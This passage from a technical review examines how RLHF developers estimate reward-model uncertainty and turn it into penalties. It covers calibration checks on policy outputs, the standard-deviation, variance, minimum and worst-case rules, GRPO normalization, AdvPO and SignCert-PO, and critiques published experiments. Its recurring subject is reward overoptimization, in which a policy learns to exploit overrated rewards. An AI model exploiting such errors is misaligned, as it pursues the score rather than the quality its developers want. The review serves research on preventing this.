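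Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 for probabilities (ECE) and below 0.04 for bounds (EBCE). The figure for bounds is not very impressive, because zero-width bounds would have an EBCE of at most 0.05 when the ECE is 0.10. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, which the paper examines more closely, the EBCE was below 0.01. But the smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, which alone makes large violations less likely.

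The project's web page presents 0.10 and 0.04 as limits for every configuration. The paper calls them typical and describes an exception, in which the bounds from the small heads got sharply worse on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter backbone. The researchers suspect overfitting. This case shows that a method's bounds may not hold on a large backbone even if they hold on a small one.

The comparison is also less fair because the linear head's bounds are set at half the uncertainty, while those for small heads and dropout are set at twice the uncertainty. For the same uncertainties, the linear head's predictions count as confident at a quarter of the lead required for the other methods, which could partly explain its high scores. Plotting confident errors against confident correct predictions over a range of multipliers would be fairer, because it would show each method's whole curve.

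*RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters, so above that size its results compare only the small heads with the linear head. It tested no deep ensemble of complete models and no epinet. The researchers deliberately trained no policies, to keep the quality of the uncertainty separate from everything else that affects reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that their score may not capture how useful an estimate is downstream. The paper is a good guide to which reward models to try, but it gives only weak evidence about which uncertainty estimate to subtract from the reward.

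### Testing on the policy's own responses

The responses in a benchmark don't come from a policy trained against the reward model under test. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that repeated policy training can move towards regions where calibration fails. For a penalty, the developer has to compare errors with uncertainty on responses from the policy that is being optimized:

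1. Save the policy at several points during training. At each point, sample a response to each of several hundred prompts, along with a response from the reference policy.
2. Get a reference judgment for each pair from people, a program that checks answers, or a stronger model.
3. Compute the reward model's lead for the policy's response and the uncertainty of that lead, which an ensemble gives as the standard deviation of the members' leads.
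4. Sort the pairs by uncertainty into groups and compare the errors with the uncertainty in each group.

Using leads avoids errors from the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards. If the reference is another reward model, its rewards may also have different units, so the developer should fit a conversion factor on held-out pairs and keep it fixed.

The following invented numbers show what can go wrong:

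| Group of pairs | Estimated standard deviation | Root-mean-square error, held-out pairs | Root-mean-square error, policy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain quarter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Second quarter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Third quarter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Most uncertain quarter | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

On held-out pairs, the predicted uncertainties match the errors. On the policy's responses, the errors are almost the same size in every quarter of the data, sorted by uncertainty, so a penalty for uncertainty would lower rewards mostly at random. Multiplying the uncertainties by a constant wouldn't fix this, because errors are four times the predicted size in the least uncertain quarter and nearly the predicted size in the most uncertain quarter. The developer should also average the errors without squaring them to see whether rewards are too high or too low, since a policy learns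 to exploit only the ones that are too high.

People's choices between responses can reveal the same problem without a reference reward. Suppose a group of 200 comparisons has predicted leads of about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy's responses should win about 88% of these comparisons. If they win only 60%, the typical true lead is closer to 0.4, more than five standard deviations below the prediction. Chance could explain a gap of about five percentage points in a group this size, but not a gap of 28.

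The reference judgments should cover a random sample of the policy's responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model during training, which saves money. Labels collected this way can't be used alone for the check, because they leave out the most dangerous errors, which are those with low uncertainty. A single held-out reward model is also an imperfect reference. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that it may share training data, style preferences or blind spots with the models it checks.

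The same paper recommends checking whether simpler factors explain the link between disagreement and error. Long responses, for example, may have both larger errors and larger uncertainty, in which case a penalty on length would work just as well. A developer can test this by comparing the errors of high- and low-uncertainty responses of similar length, and then doing the same for responses with similar rewards. If the difference in error disappears, the uncertainty adds no information about error beyond what length or reward already provides.

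Best-of-n sampling is a first test that takes less compute and can be run before any policy training. The developer compares the reward model's errors and uncertainty on best-of-100 responses with those on randomly chosen ones. If the errors are larger on the best-of-100 responses but the uncertainty isn't, a penalty based on that uncertainty is unlikely to stop a trained policy from producing the same kind of response.

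### Calibration during an actual training run

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration while a policy trained, which is rare. A judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model estimated the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, and they used this probability as the reward. They adjusted the probabilities with two parameters, which they fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and then kept fixed. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 100 steps with GRPO. They checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge never saw.

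The first judge's ECE over the whole run was 0.074. A second judge, with the same backbone but with probabilities taken from next-token predictions, had an ECE of 0.141. The first judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate it.

A second run used only 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time. To correct the overestimate, Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest adjusting the probabilities again with about 100 labeled answers to hard problems.

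Agnihotri and Kapoor saw something similar on a fixed set of programming answers. After the adjustment for mathematics, the ECE on code was 0.142, and refitting with 100 labeled code answers lowered it to 0.090. Only 74% of the code answers with an unadjusted probability above 90% were correct. They think a model that reads code without running it cannot detect some bugs.

This evidence is limited because each reward had only one training run and the researchers work for the company that built the judge. They also measured the calibration of a single probability, not whether epistemic uncertainty tracks errors. Still, their results show that 100 steps of training need not ruin calibration, and that a change in prompt difficulty can be enough to turn slight underconfidence into overconfidence. A developer who changes the mix of prompts should therefore repeat the check, even if the reward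 model stays the same.

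## Turning uncertainty into a penalty

Even a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate has no effect on a policy until the developer uses it to change the reward. Developers usually do this by subtracting a penalty from responses whose rewards are uncertain. They have to decide how large the penalty should be and make sure that the training algorithm doesn't cancel or distort it.

### Four rules

Write $\bar r$ for a response's mean reward and $u$ for its standard deviation. The two simplest rules subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or of the variance:

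$$\bar r - k\,u \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r - c\,u^2.$$

Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a reward of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before any penalty, the first response leads by 0.4. Under the standard-deviation rule, its penalty is 0.8k larger, so the second response ranks higher once k exceeds 0.5. Under the variance rule, its penalty is 0.96c larger, so the second response ranks higher once c exceeds about 0.42.

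The rules treat this pair alike at these two values, but they differ on other responses. For a response with a standard deviation of 3, the first rule subtracts 1.5 and the second subtracts 3.75. The variance rule therefore penalizes the most uncertain responses more heavily. Its coefficient c also depends on the units of the reward. If all rewards double, c has to be halved, but the same k still works.

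The variance rule is noisier too, because the relative error of an estimated variance is about twice that of an estimated standard deviation. In practice the choice may not matter much. Yang and colleagues tried both rules in best-of-n sampling with their 70-million-parameter reward model and got similar results, though the variance rule may have done slightly better.

A third rule uses the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives. It has no coefficient to choose, but adding members to improve the estimate also makes the penalty larger. If the members' rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below.

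The fourth rule takes the worst case over a confidence region, a set of plausible weights for the reward head. With the Gaussian posterior from the last-layer Laplace approximation, the region is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat w$, and the lowest reward inside it is

$$\min_{(w-\hat w)^\top H (w-\hat w)\,\le\, b^2} w^\top z = \hat w^\top z - b\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

For a single response, this is the standard-deviation rule with b in place of k. A b of 1.6 leaves a 5% chance that one response's true reward is below its bound, but b has to be about 65 for the region to contain all 4,096 weights of the head with 95% probability, and so cover every possible response at once. A penalty of 65 standard deviations would outweigh almost any reward, so a developer who uses a confidence region has to tune its size.

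### Where the variance rule comes from

The variance rule follows from a particular kind of worst case. Let $p$ be the posterior distribution of a response's reward. An imaginary opponent can replace it with any other distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$. The opponent's best result is

$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

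If $p$ is Gaussian, the opponent does best by moving the whole distribution down without changing its width. Moving it by $\delta$ lowers the reward by $\delta$ and costs $\tau\delta^2/(2u^2)$. The best distance is $\delta=u^2/\tau$, which gives

$$\bar r-\frac{u^2}{\tau}+\frac{u^2}{2\tau} = \bar r-\frac{u^2}{2\tau}.$$

This is the variance rule with $c=1/(2\tau)$. If the opponent's KL divergence is capped at $\epsilon$ instead of penalized, the opponent can shift the distribution by at most $u\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which gives the standard-deviation rule with $k=\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For example, $k=1$ corresponds to $\epsilon=0.5$.

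A very similar calculation rewards uncertainty. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ makes each response more likely in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is uncertain and the developer averages this factor over the posterior, the effective reward for a Gaussian is

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \bar r+\frac{u^2}{2\beta}.$$

The sign is now positive because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest possible rewards. With β = 0.1, the two responses in the example would get 7.0 and 1.8 instead of 2.0 and 1.6.

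Neither formula follows from maximizing the expected reward, which depends only on the mean. If the posterior were exactly right, a developer could also safely select responses by their posterior mean, because a response's expected true reward would equal that mean however the developer picked it. So the reason to add a penalty is that the developer distrusts the posterior, or believes that a very bad response does more harm than a very good one does good. The first reason is strong for reward models, because their uncertainty estimates often fail on the responses that an optimized policy generates.

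### A default for the coefficient

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents the penalty and the bonus as two branches of one expression. It uses the pessimistic branch to explain rules that developers had adopted as heuristics. When $\tau$ is very large, the opponent can barely move the distribution, so the result is the mean. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest reward, so the result is the ensemble minimum. For a Gaussian posterior, any value in between gives the variance rule.

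They then set $\tau$ equal to $\beta$, the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training, so that $c=1/(2\beta)$ and the developer has nothing left to tune. The units are consistent, since doubling all rewards and $\beta$ halves $c$, as it should. But the derivation gives no reason why $\tau$, which sets how much to distrust the reward model, should equal $\beta$, which sets how strongly to penalize moving the policy. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal.

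The default can also be severe. A KL coefficient of 0.05 gives c = 10, which lowers the rewards in the example from 2.0 and 1.6 to −8.0 and 1.2. Developers who tune c can partly compensate for standard deviations that are too large or too small, but a fixed c requires the standard deviations to be right.

Hahami and colleagues trained no policy. Their only test is an illustration with ten ensemble members, eight of which give a response a high reward while two give it a low one. The following calculation uses the same pattern, with eight rewards of 3 and two of 0, so the mean is 2.4 and the variance 1.6:

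| Price τ | Exact worst case | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

At low prices, the variance rule gives the response a lower reward than any ensemble member does. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because a handful of rewards doesn't provide enough information about the shape of the distribution to improve on a Gaussian.

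### When members disagree only about the zero point

All these rules can go wrong if they use the uncertainty of individual rewards, because preference data don't determine the zero point of each prompt's rewards. If one ensemble member scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0, the members agree on the difference but are 4 apart on each response, so the standard deviation of each response's reward is 2.8.

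Here the standard-deviation rule subtracts the same amount from both rewards, which is harmless by itself. The problem arises when the members also disagree about the responses. In the Laplace example with a shared variance of 9, two responses with additional standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 got nearly equal penalties. The variance rule handles this better because their variances still differ by 0.96, as they would without the shared variance.

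Taking the ensemble minimum works worst here. The second member's rewards are lower by 4, so its reward is the minimum for almost every response to the prompt, and the first member has almost no effect. If the second member overrates a response by 3, the minimum includes the whole error.

One fix is to centre the rewards during training, as *RewardUQ* does with an extra loss term. But that term acts only on the training comparisons, so the members' zero points can still diverge on unfamiliar prompts.

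A more reliable repair is to subtract a reference response to the same prompt before measuring the spread. Each member computes

$$r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and the developer uses the mean and standard deviation of these leads. With the second response as the reference, both members give the first response a lead of 1, and the standard deviation is zero. A response from the starting policy is a sensible reference, since it probably resembles the training data. If the reference itself is unusual, its uncertainty enters every lead for that prompt.

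Zhai and colleagues centre the penalty instead of the rewards. They subtract $k(u-\bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of all responses seen so far. This keeps the penalty from lowering the average reward, but $u$ still includes the disagreement about where zero is.

### What group normalization does to a penalty

For a group with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, GRPO gives response j the advantage

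$$A_j = \frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Positive advantages make responses more likely, and negative ones make them less likely. If every response in the group has the same penalty, the mean falls by the same amount, so the penalty cancels. That makes sense for ranking the responses, but it also means that a prompt affects the policy as strongly as any other even when the reward model is very unsure about every response to it. To reduce that effect, the developer would have to scale down the group's advantages after normalization.

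Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel penalties even when they differ between responses. For example, in a group of two responses with rewards 2.0 and 1.0, a penalty of 0.9 on the first reduces its lead from 1.0 to 0.1, but the advantages remain 1 and −1. In a group of two, a penalty has no effect unless it changes the order.

A single large penalty has the opposite problem. Suppose that the last of four responses gets a penalty of 10:

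| Reward | Advantage | Penalized reward | Advantage after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 1.6 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| 1.2 | −0.45 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | −1.34 | −9.2 | −1.73 |

The penalty nearly erases the differences between the other three responses, and the third now gets reinforced even though it was below average before. Capping the penalty would limit this.

Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a penalty that narrows a response's lead over the rest of its group weakens the update. A penalty shared by the whole group still cancels. Rescaling can also cause problems in PPO. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made them shrink over time and slowed learning. Without that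 division, subtracting a penalty acted like lowering the learning rate, so the method multiplies the penalized rewards by a factor that restores their original scale.

### Why a KL penalty is not a substitute

For a sampled response, the KL penalty is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL term is zero for every response, including bizarre ones that the reward model badly overrates. An uncertainty penalty applies from the first step. Zhai and colleagues point out that the KL term can also become negative. If the policy samples a bad response that is now less likely than it was under the reference policy, the KL term adds to the reward.

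The KL penalty also charges the policy for moving to a clearly better kind of answer that the preference data cover well.

The two penalties can work together. With both in the objective, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r(x,y)-k\,u(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

At β = 0.1 and k = 0.5, a response whose reward has a standard deviation of 1 is about 150 times less likely than one with no reward uncertainty but the same mean reward and reference probability. β controls how strongly the policy responds to both rewards and penalties, while k sets how much additional reward offsets a given uncertainty.

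### Choosing k without a gold reward

In experiments with a gold reward model, researchers can try several values of k and keep the one with the highest gold reward. A developer training on human preferences has no gold reward to compare. The proxy reward cannot replace it, because the proxy reward is normally highest at k = 0.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* describes a way to choose the size of the confidence region without a gold reward. The researchers tried four sizes and tracked the average uncertainty of the policy's responses. Among the sizes that kept this average stable late in training, they chose the one with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. This is practical, but it works only if the uncertainty rises when the policy starts to exploit errors in the proxy reward. Otherwise, the average stays stable and the procedure does not detect the exploitation.

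A small number of human judgments gives a more direct answer. The developer can first correct the scale of the standard deviations on held-out comparisons, so that k = 1 means roughly a one-in-six chance that the true lead is below the penalized one. Best-of-n sampling then allows a comparison of several values of k without training a policy:

1. Sample 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and compute their rewards and uncertainties once.
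2. For each k, find the response with the highest penalized reward.
3. Ask people to compare the winners for two values of k, but only on prompts where the winners differ.

If k = 0.5 and k = 1 pick different responses to 300 of the prompts, 300 judgments measure the preference between them with a standard error of about three percentage points. The best k for reinforcement learning may be larger, because a trained policy can move further from the training data than best-of-100 sampling does. But a very large k selects for low uncertainty alone, and the policy learns to write whatever most resembles the training data.

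### One worst case for all responses

A penalty on each response assumes the worst about each one separately, even if no single reward function could be that bad for all of them. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), the method that *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* proposes, looks for one set of head weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|w-\hat w\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top z(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top z(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

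where $M$ summarizes the embeddings in the preference data and plays the part of the Hessian. The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as the ones that raters chose.

Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. The inner minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat w^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy's average response has moved from the average reference, measured in directions where there are few data. In training, each response's reward falls by

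$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}\;z^\top M^{-1}g,$$

which is largest for responses that lie furthest along the direction in which the policy is already moving. For responses on the opposite side, it can be a bonus.

Suppose the policy writes two responses equally often. One differs from the reference by +1 in a feature that the data doesn't cover, and the other by −1. With b = 1 and $M$ equal to the identity matrix, a penalty on each response subtracts 1 from both rewards. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the two differences average to zero. An error in the feature's weight would overrate one response and underrate the other by the same amount, leaving the average reward unchanged. If the policy then shifts towards the first response, $g$ grows and AdvPO applies a penalty.

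The paper proves that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response, and reports better policies as a result. But the region is much too small to be a confidence region for all the weights. The researchers tried $b^2$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for a model whose head has about 4,000 weights.

### Could a small change flip the sign?

Ono and colleagues see the shared worst case as a weakness because it corrects all responses along one direction. Two responses equally far along that direction get the same correction, even if only one has a reliable reward. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), appeared in April 2026 and treats each response separately again. It checks only whether the response's advantage has the right sign, because the sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

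With Dr.GRPO's advantage, the smallest change in the head's weights that could flip the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|z_j-\bar z\|},$$

where $\bar z$ is the group's average embedding. SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. This subtracts $\epsilon\|z_j-\bar z\|$ from the size of the advantage, whether it is positive or negative. An ordinary penalty always pushes uncertain responses down, while SignCert-PO first pushes their advantages towards zero.

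The penalty can push an advantage past zero and reverse its sign. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.4, at distances of 0.5 and 2 from the average embedding. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.8 and 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the first advantage becomes 0.25 and the second −0.2, so training suppresses the second response. A response with an advantage of −0.4 at distance 2 gets +0.2, so training reinforces it even though the reward model scores it below average. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction q of the advantages in each batch changes sign.

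Reversing signs is hard to justify from uncertainty alone, because a sign that could be wrong isn't necessarily likely to be wrong. Ono and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version from the last-layer Laplace approximation, in which the probability of a wrong sign is $\Phi(-|A_j|/s_j)$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the advantage and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This probability is always below 50%, so it could justify shrinking an advantage but not reversing it. Their experiments use the version without the Hessian.

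SignCert-PO was tested with gold judges on summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. Its reward models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold judge preferred to a reference response. BSPO (behavior-supported policy optimization) keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses in the training data. The ensemble penalty used three smaller reward models.

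| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
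| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it was slightly behind plain Dr.GRPO and far behind BSPO. It added almost no time to a training step. The ensemble penalty and BSPO were run three times in each of the first two settings but only once in each of the others, and AdvPO was run only once with each of the two larger models on TL;DR. When Gemma 3, a language model unrelated to the others, judged the Pythia 1B policies, win rates were lower but the methods ranked in the same order.

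The largest improvement was from 21.0% to 60.0%, with Pythia 1B, but perfectly timed early stopping would have closed most of that gap, because Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% before declining. A version of SignCert-PO that ignored the embeddings and reduced the weight of responses with small advantages reached 54.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving less weight to responses close to the group average, and only about 6 points came from the distance between embeddings. SignCert-PO also still needed a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, its gold reward collapsed just as Dr.GRPO's did.

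The choice of q mattered even more than the distances. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20% at q = 0.1, 60% at q = 0.4 and 53% at q = 0.5. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was highest at q = 0.1 and fell as q increased. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the win rate on the evaluation prompts, as scored by the gold judge. A developer without a gold reward could not do this.

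## What happened when policies were trained against penalized rewards

Penalized rewards have usually produced better policies than unpenalized ones. In the tests of SignCert-PO, however, the ensemble penalty did worse than plain Dr.GRPO in four of six settings. Even when a penalized policy does better, it often differs from the baseline in other ways too.

Averaging several reward models can improve a policy even without a penalty for disagreement, because some of their errors cancel. Suppose again that a reward model scores 100 equally good responses with errors of standard deviation 1, so the winner's reward is about 2.5 too high. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the excess to 1.1. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 1.9. To measure what the penalty adds, an experiment has to compare the ensemble's mean reward with and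 without the penalty. Several of the best-known results instead compare a penalized ensemble with a single reward model.

### Deep ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, set the pattern for most later work. They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues but added 25% label noise to make the preference data more realistic. They combined the ensemble members' rewards by taking the mean, the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

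Coste and colleagues found that the two conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70% in best-of-n sampling. In PPO, the rules always reduced overoptimization and produced better policies than a single reward model did.

The 70% is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero. If the starting policy's gold reward is set to 0 and training against a single reward model raises it to 0.5, a 70% improvement on that result means a gold reward of 0.85. If every reward were 1 higher, the same difference would be an improvement of 23%. Averaging also seems to have helped even without the penalty, since Yang and colleagues, in their summary of this work, list the plain mean among the combinations that mitigated overoptimization.

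Some PPO runs lasted 10,000 steps, with 44-million-parameter reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.01. In these runs, the gold reward stayed close to its best when the policy trained against an ensemble. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, and that performance seems to stay near its best however far the policy is optimized. These are strong conclusions to draw from such small reward models, especially since the KL penalty was active throughout. At a KL divergence of 150, where most of their plots end, this penalty subtracts an average of 1.5 from the reward. Ensembles still helped when label noise was increased to 35%.

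These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the reward models in the long runs were less than a hundredth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. Later researchers kept the gold-model design but looked for uncertainty estimates that take less memory than several complete models.

### Laplace penalties in best-of-n sampling

The 2024 experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates the penalty's effect better than most. The Laplace approximation leaves the fitted weights unchanged, so the penalized and unpenalized versions start from the same reward, and averaging does not contribute to the difference between them.

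The reward model had 70 million parameters, far below a billion. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled its training data and scored the results. The 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

From these responses, Yang and colleagues could estimate the result of best-of-n sampling for every n up to 12,500 without generating new ones. They sorted each prompt's N responses from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The response in position i wins a random group of n with probability

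$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With four responses and n = 2, for example, there are six pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward is selected from three of them, the second from two and the third from one. The estimate is therefore one-half of the top response's gold reward, plus one-third of the second's and one-sixth of the third's. At n = 12,500, there is only one possible group per prompt, so the estimate uses only 1,000 selected responses.

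Without a penalty, the gold reward began to fall at large n. The Laplace penalty helped considerably, and it lowered rewards more as n grew, as a useful uncertainty estimate should. Yang and colleagues plot this for several penalty coefficients.

An ensemble without Laplace penalties also did much better than the single reward model, and adding the penalties improved it further. However, the combined method assumes that the members' errors are independent. If each of five members has a variance of 1, the method calculates a variance of 0.2 for their mean. Errors that all the members share don't average out, so the true variance could be close to 1, and the penalty would be too small for those errors.

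Best-of-n sampling also tests a penalty under fairly mild optimization. By the usual formula, choosing from 12,500 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 8.4, while the PPO plots of Coste and colleagues extend to 150. Best-of-n sampling would need at least $4\times10^{65}$ responses to reach 150. The two methods can overoptimize by different amounts at the same KL divergence, but the gap is large enough that success with one is weak evidence about the other. Yang and colleagues also claim in their conclusion the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but all the results they present are from best-of-n sampling.

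Shun Zhang, Zhenfang Chen and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of ensemble in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. According to Yang and colleagues, LoRA ensembles helped about as much as ensembles of complete models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. Linear heads trained on one frozen embedding tend to reach nearly the same weights, which would explain why the last-layer ensembles helped so little.

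### LoRA ensembles in reinforcement learning

Zhai and colleagues used their diverse five-member LoRA ensemble to penalize rewards in reinforcement learning, a method they call uncertainty-penalized RLHF (UP-RLHF). They tested it on two tasks of very different size.

On the smaller task, summarizing Reddit posts, the reward model had 350 million parameters and the policy 1.3 billion. A 6-billion-parameter gold model relabeled the preference data and judged the summaries. The policy trained against the ensemble's mean reward overoptimized significantly. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean kept the uncertainty of the policy's summaries within a reasonable range and eliminated the overoptimization. Zhai and colleagues used the same ensemble in both cases and ran four random seeds, so this is good evidence that the penalty itself helped.

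The penalized policy also got a lower proxy reward than the unpenalized one, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would have rejected the better policy. Zhai and colleagues think the penalty may keep the policy from exploring unfamiliar responses, whether they are good or bad.

The larger test used Llama2-7B for both the policy and the reward model, which was trained on human preferences for helpful answers. UP-RLHF again reached a clearly higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF. But ordinary RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the result combines the effects of the penalty, averaging and LoRA. The ensemble was also more accurate on held-out preferences (72.0% against 68.5%), which alone could explain part of the improvement.

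The judge in this test is another weakness. It had 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as the reward model it was supposed to check. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had been trained on more data, but those data included the collection of human preferences that the reward model's training set came from. The two models could therefore share some errors, which the judge would miss.

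### Last-layer uncertainty at 7 billion parameters

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* tested penalized rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. In the first set of experiments, a 13-billion-parameter gold model labeled the reward model's preference data and measured the true reward of the policies' responses. The researchers used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues and the TL;DR summaries, and mislabeled 30% of the training pairs at random.

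Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small. The researchers had set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke the worst overoptimization, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary KL penalty would have had the same effect as AdvPO.

They also compared the last-layer uncertainty with the disagreement among an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models. The last-layer estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. On TL;DR, the ensemble's estimate did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five members instead of three. But both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow as training continues, so a strong relationship over a whole run doesn't prove that the uncertainty can be used to identify which of two responses from the same policy has the larger error.

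AdvPO's last-layer uncertainty estimate may be too low for some responses, because its matrix sums the embeddings of individual responses rather than the differences between paired ones. Suppose both responses in each of 1,000 comparisons have a value of 1 for some feature, such as politeness. The comparisons then contain no evidence about that feature's weight, so with a prior precision of 1, the weight's standard deviation should still be 1. AdvPO's matrix includes 2,000 observations of the feature and gives a standard deviation of about 0.02, before the constant that sets the size of the confidence region. If the policy later writes a rude response, the penalty will understate the uncertainty about the value of politeness.

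### Judging the 7-billion-parameter policies

A second set of experiments used reward models trained on human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If it contradicted itself or declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentage of the 200 HH prompts and of the 100 TL;DR prompts on which the method named first won or lost. The rest were mostly ties.

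| Comparison | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs. plain PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Penalty on each response vs. penalized ensemble of three 3B models | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs. plain PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs. penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
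| AdvPO vs. penalized ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO vs. penalized ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The top row shows the effect of an ordinary penalty without averaging, because both policies were trained against a single 7-billion-parameter reward model. On HH, the penalized policy won on 67 prompts and lost on 54. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. On TL;DR, the penalized policy won on 50 prompts and lost on 30, and a gap that large or larger would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The ordinary penalty probably helped with summaries, but it is unclear whether it helped with dialogues.

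AdvPO's 75 to 18 win over plain PPO on TL;DR is much more impressive, but it includes the effect of the reference responses. When PPO used the same references without using uncertainty, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 to 39. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, and one as large as the gap on HH about 7% of the time. Pooling both datasets gives 126 wins and 89 losses, a gap that chance is fairly unlikely to produce. These percentages account only for the choice of prompts, and another training run could have produced different policies.

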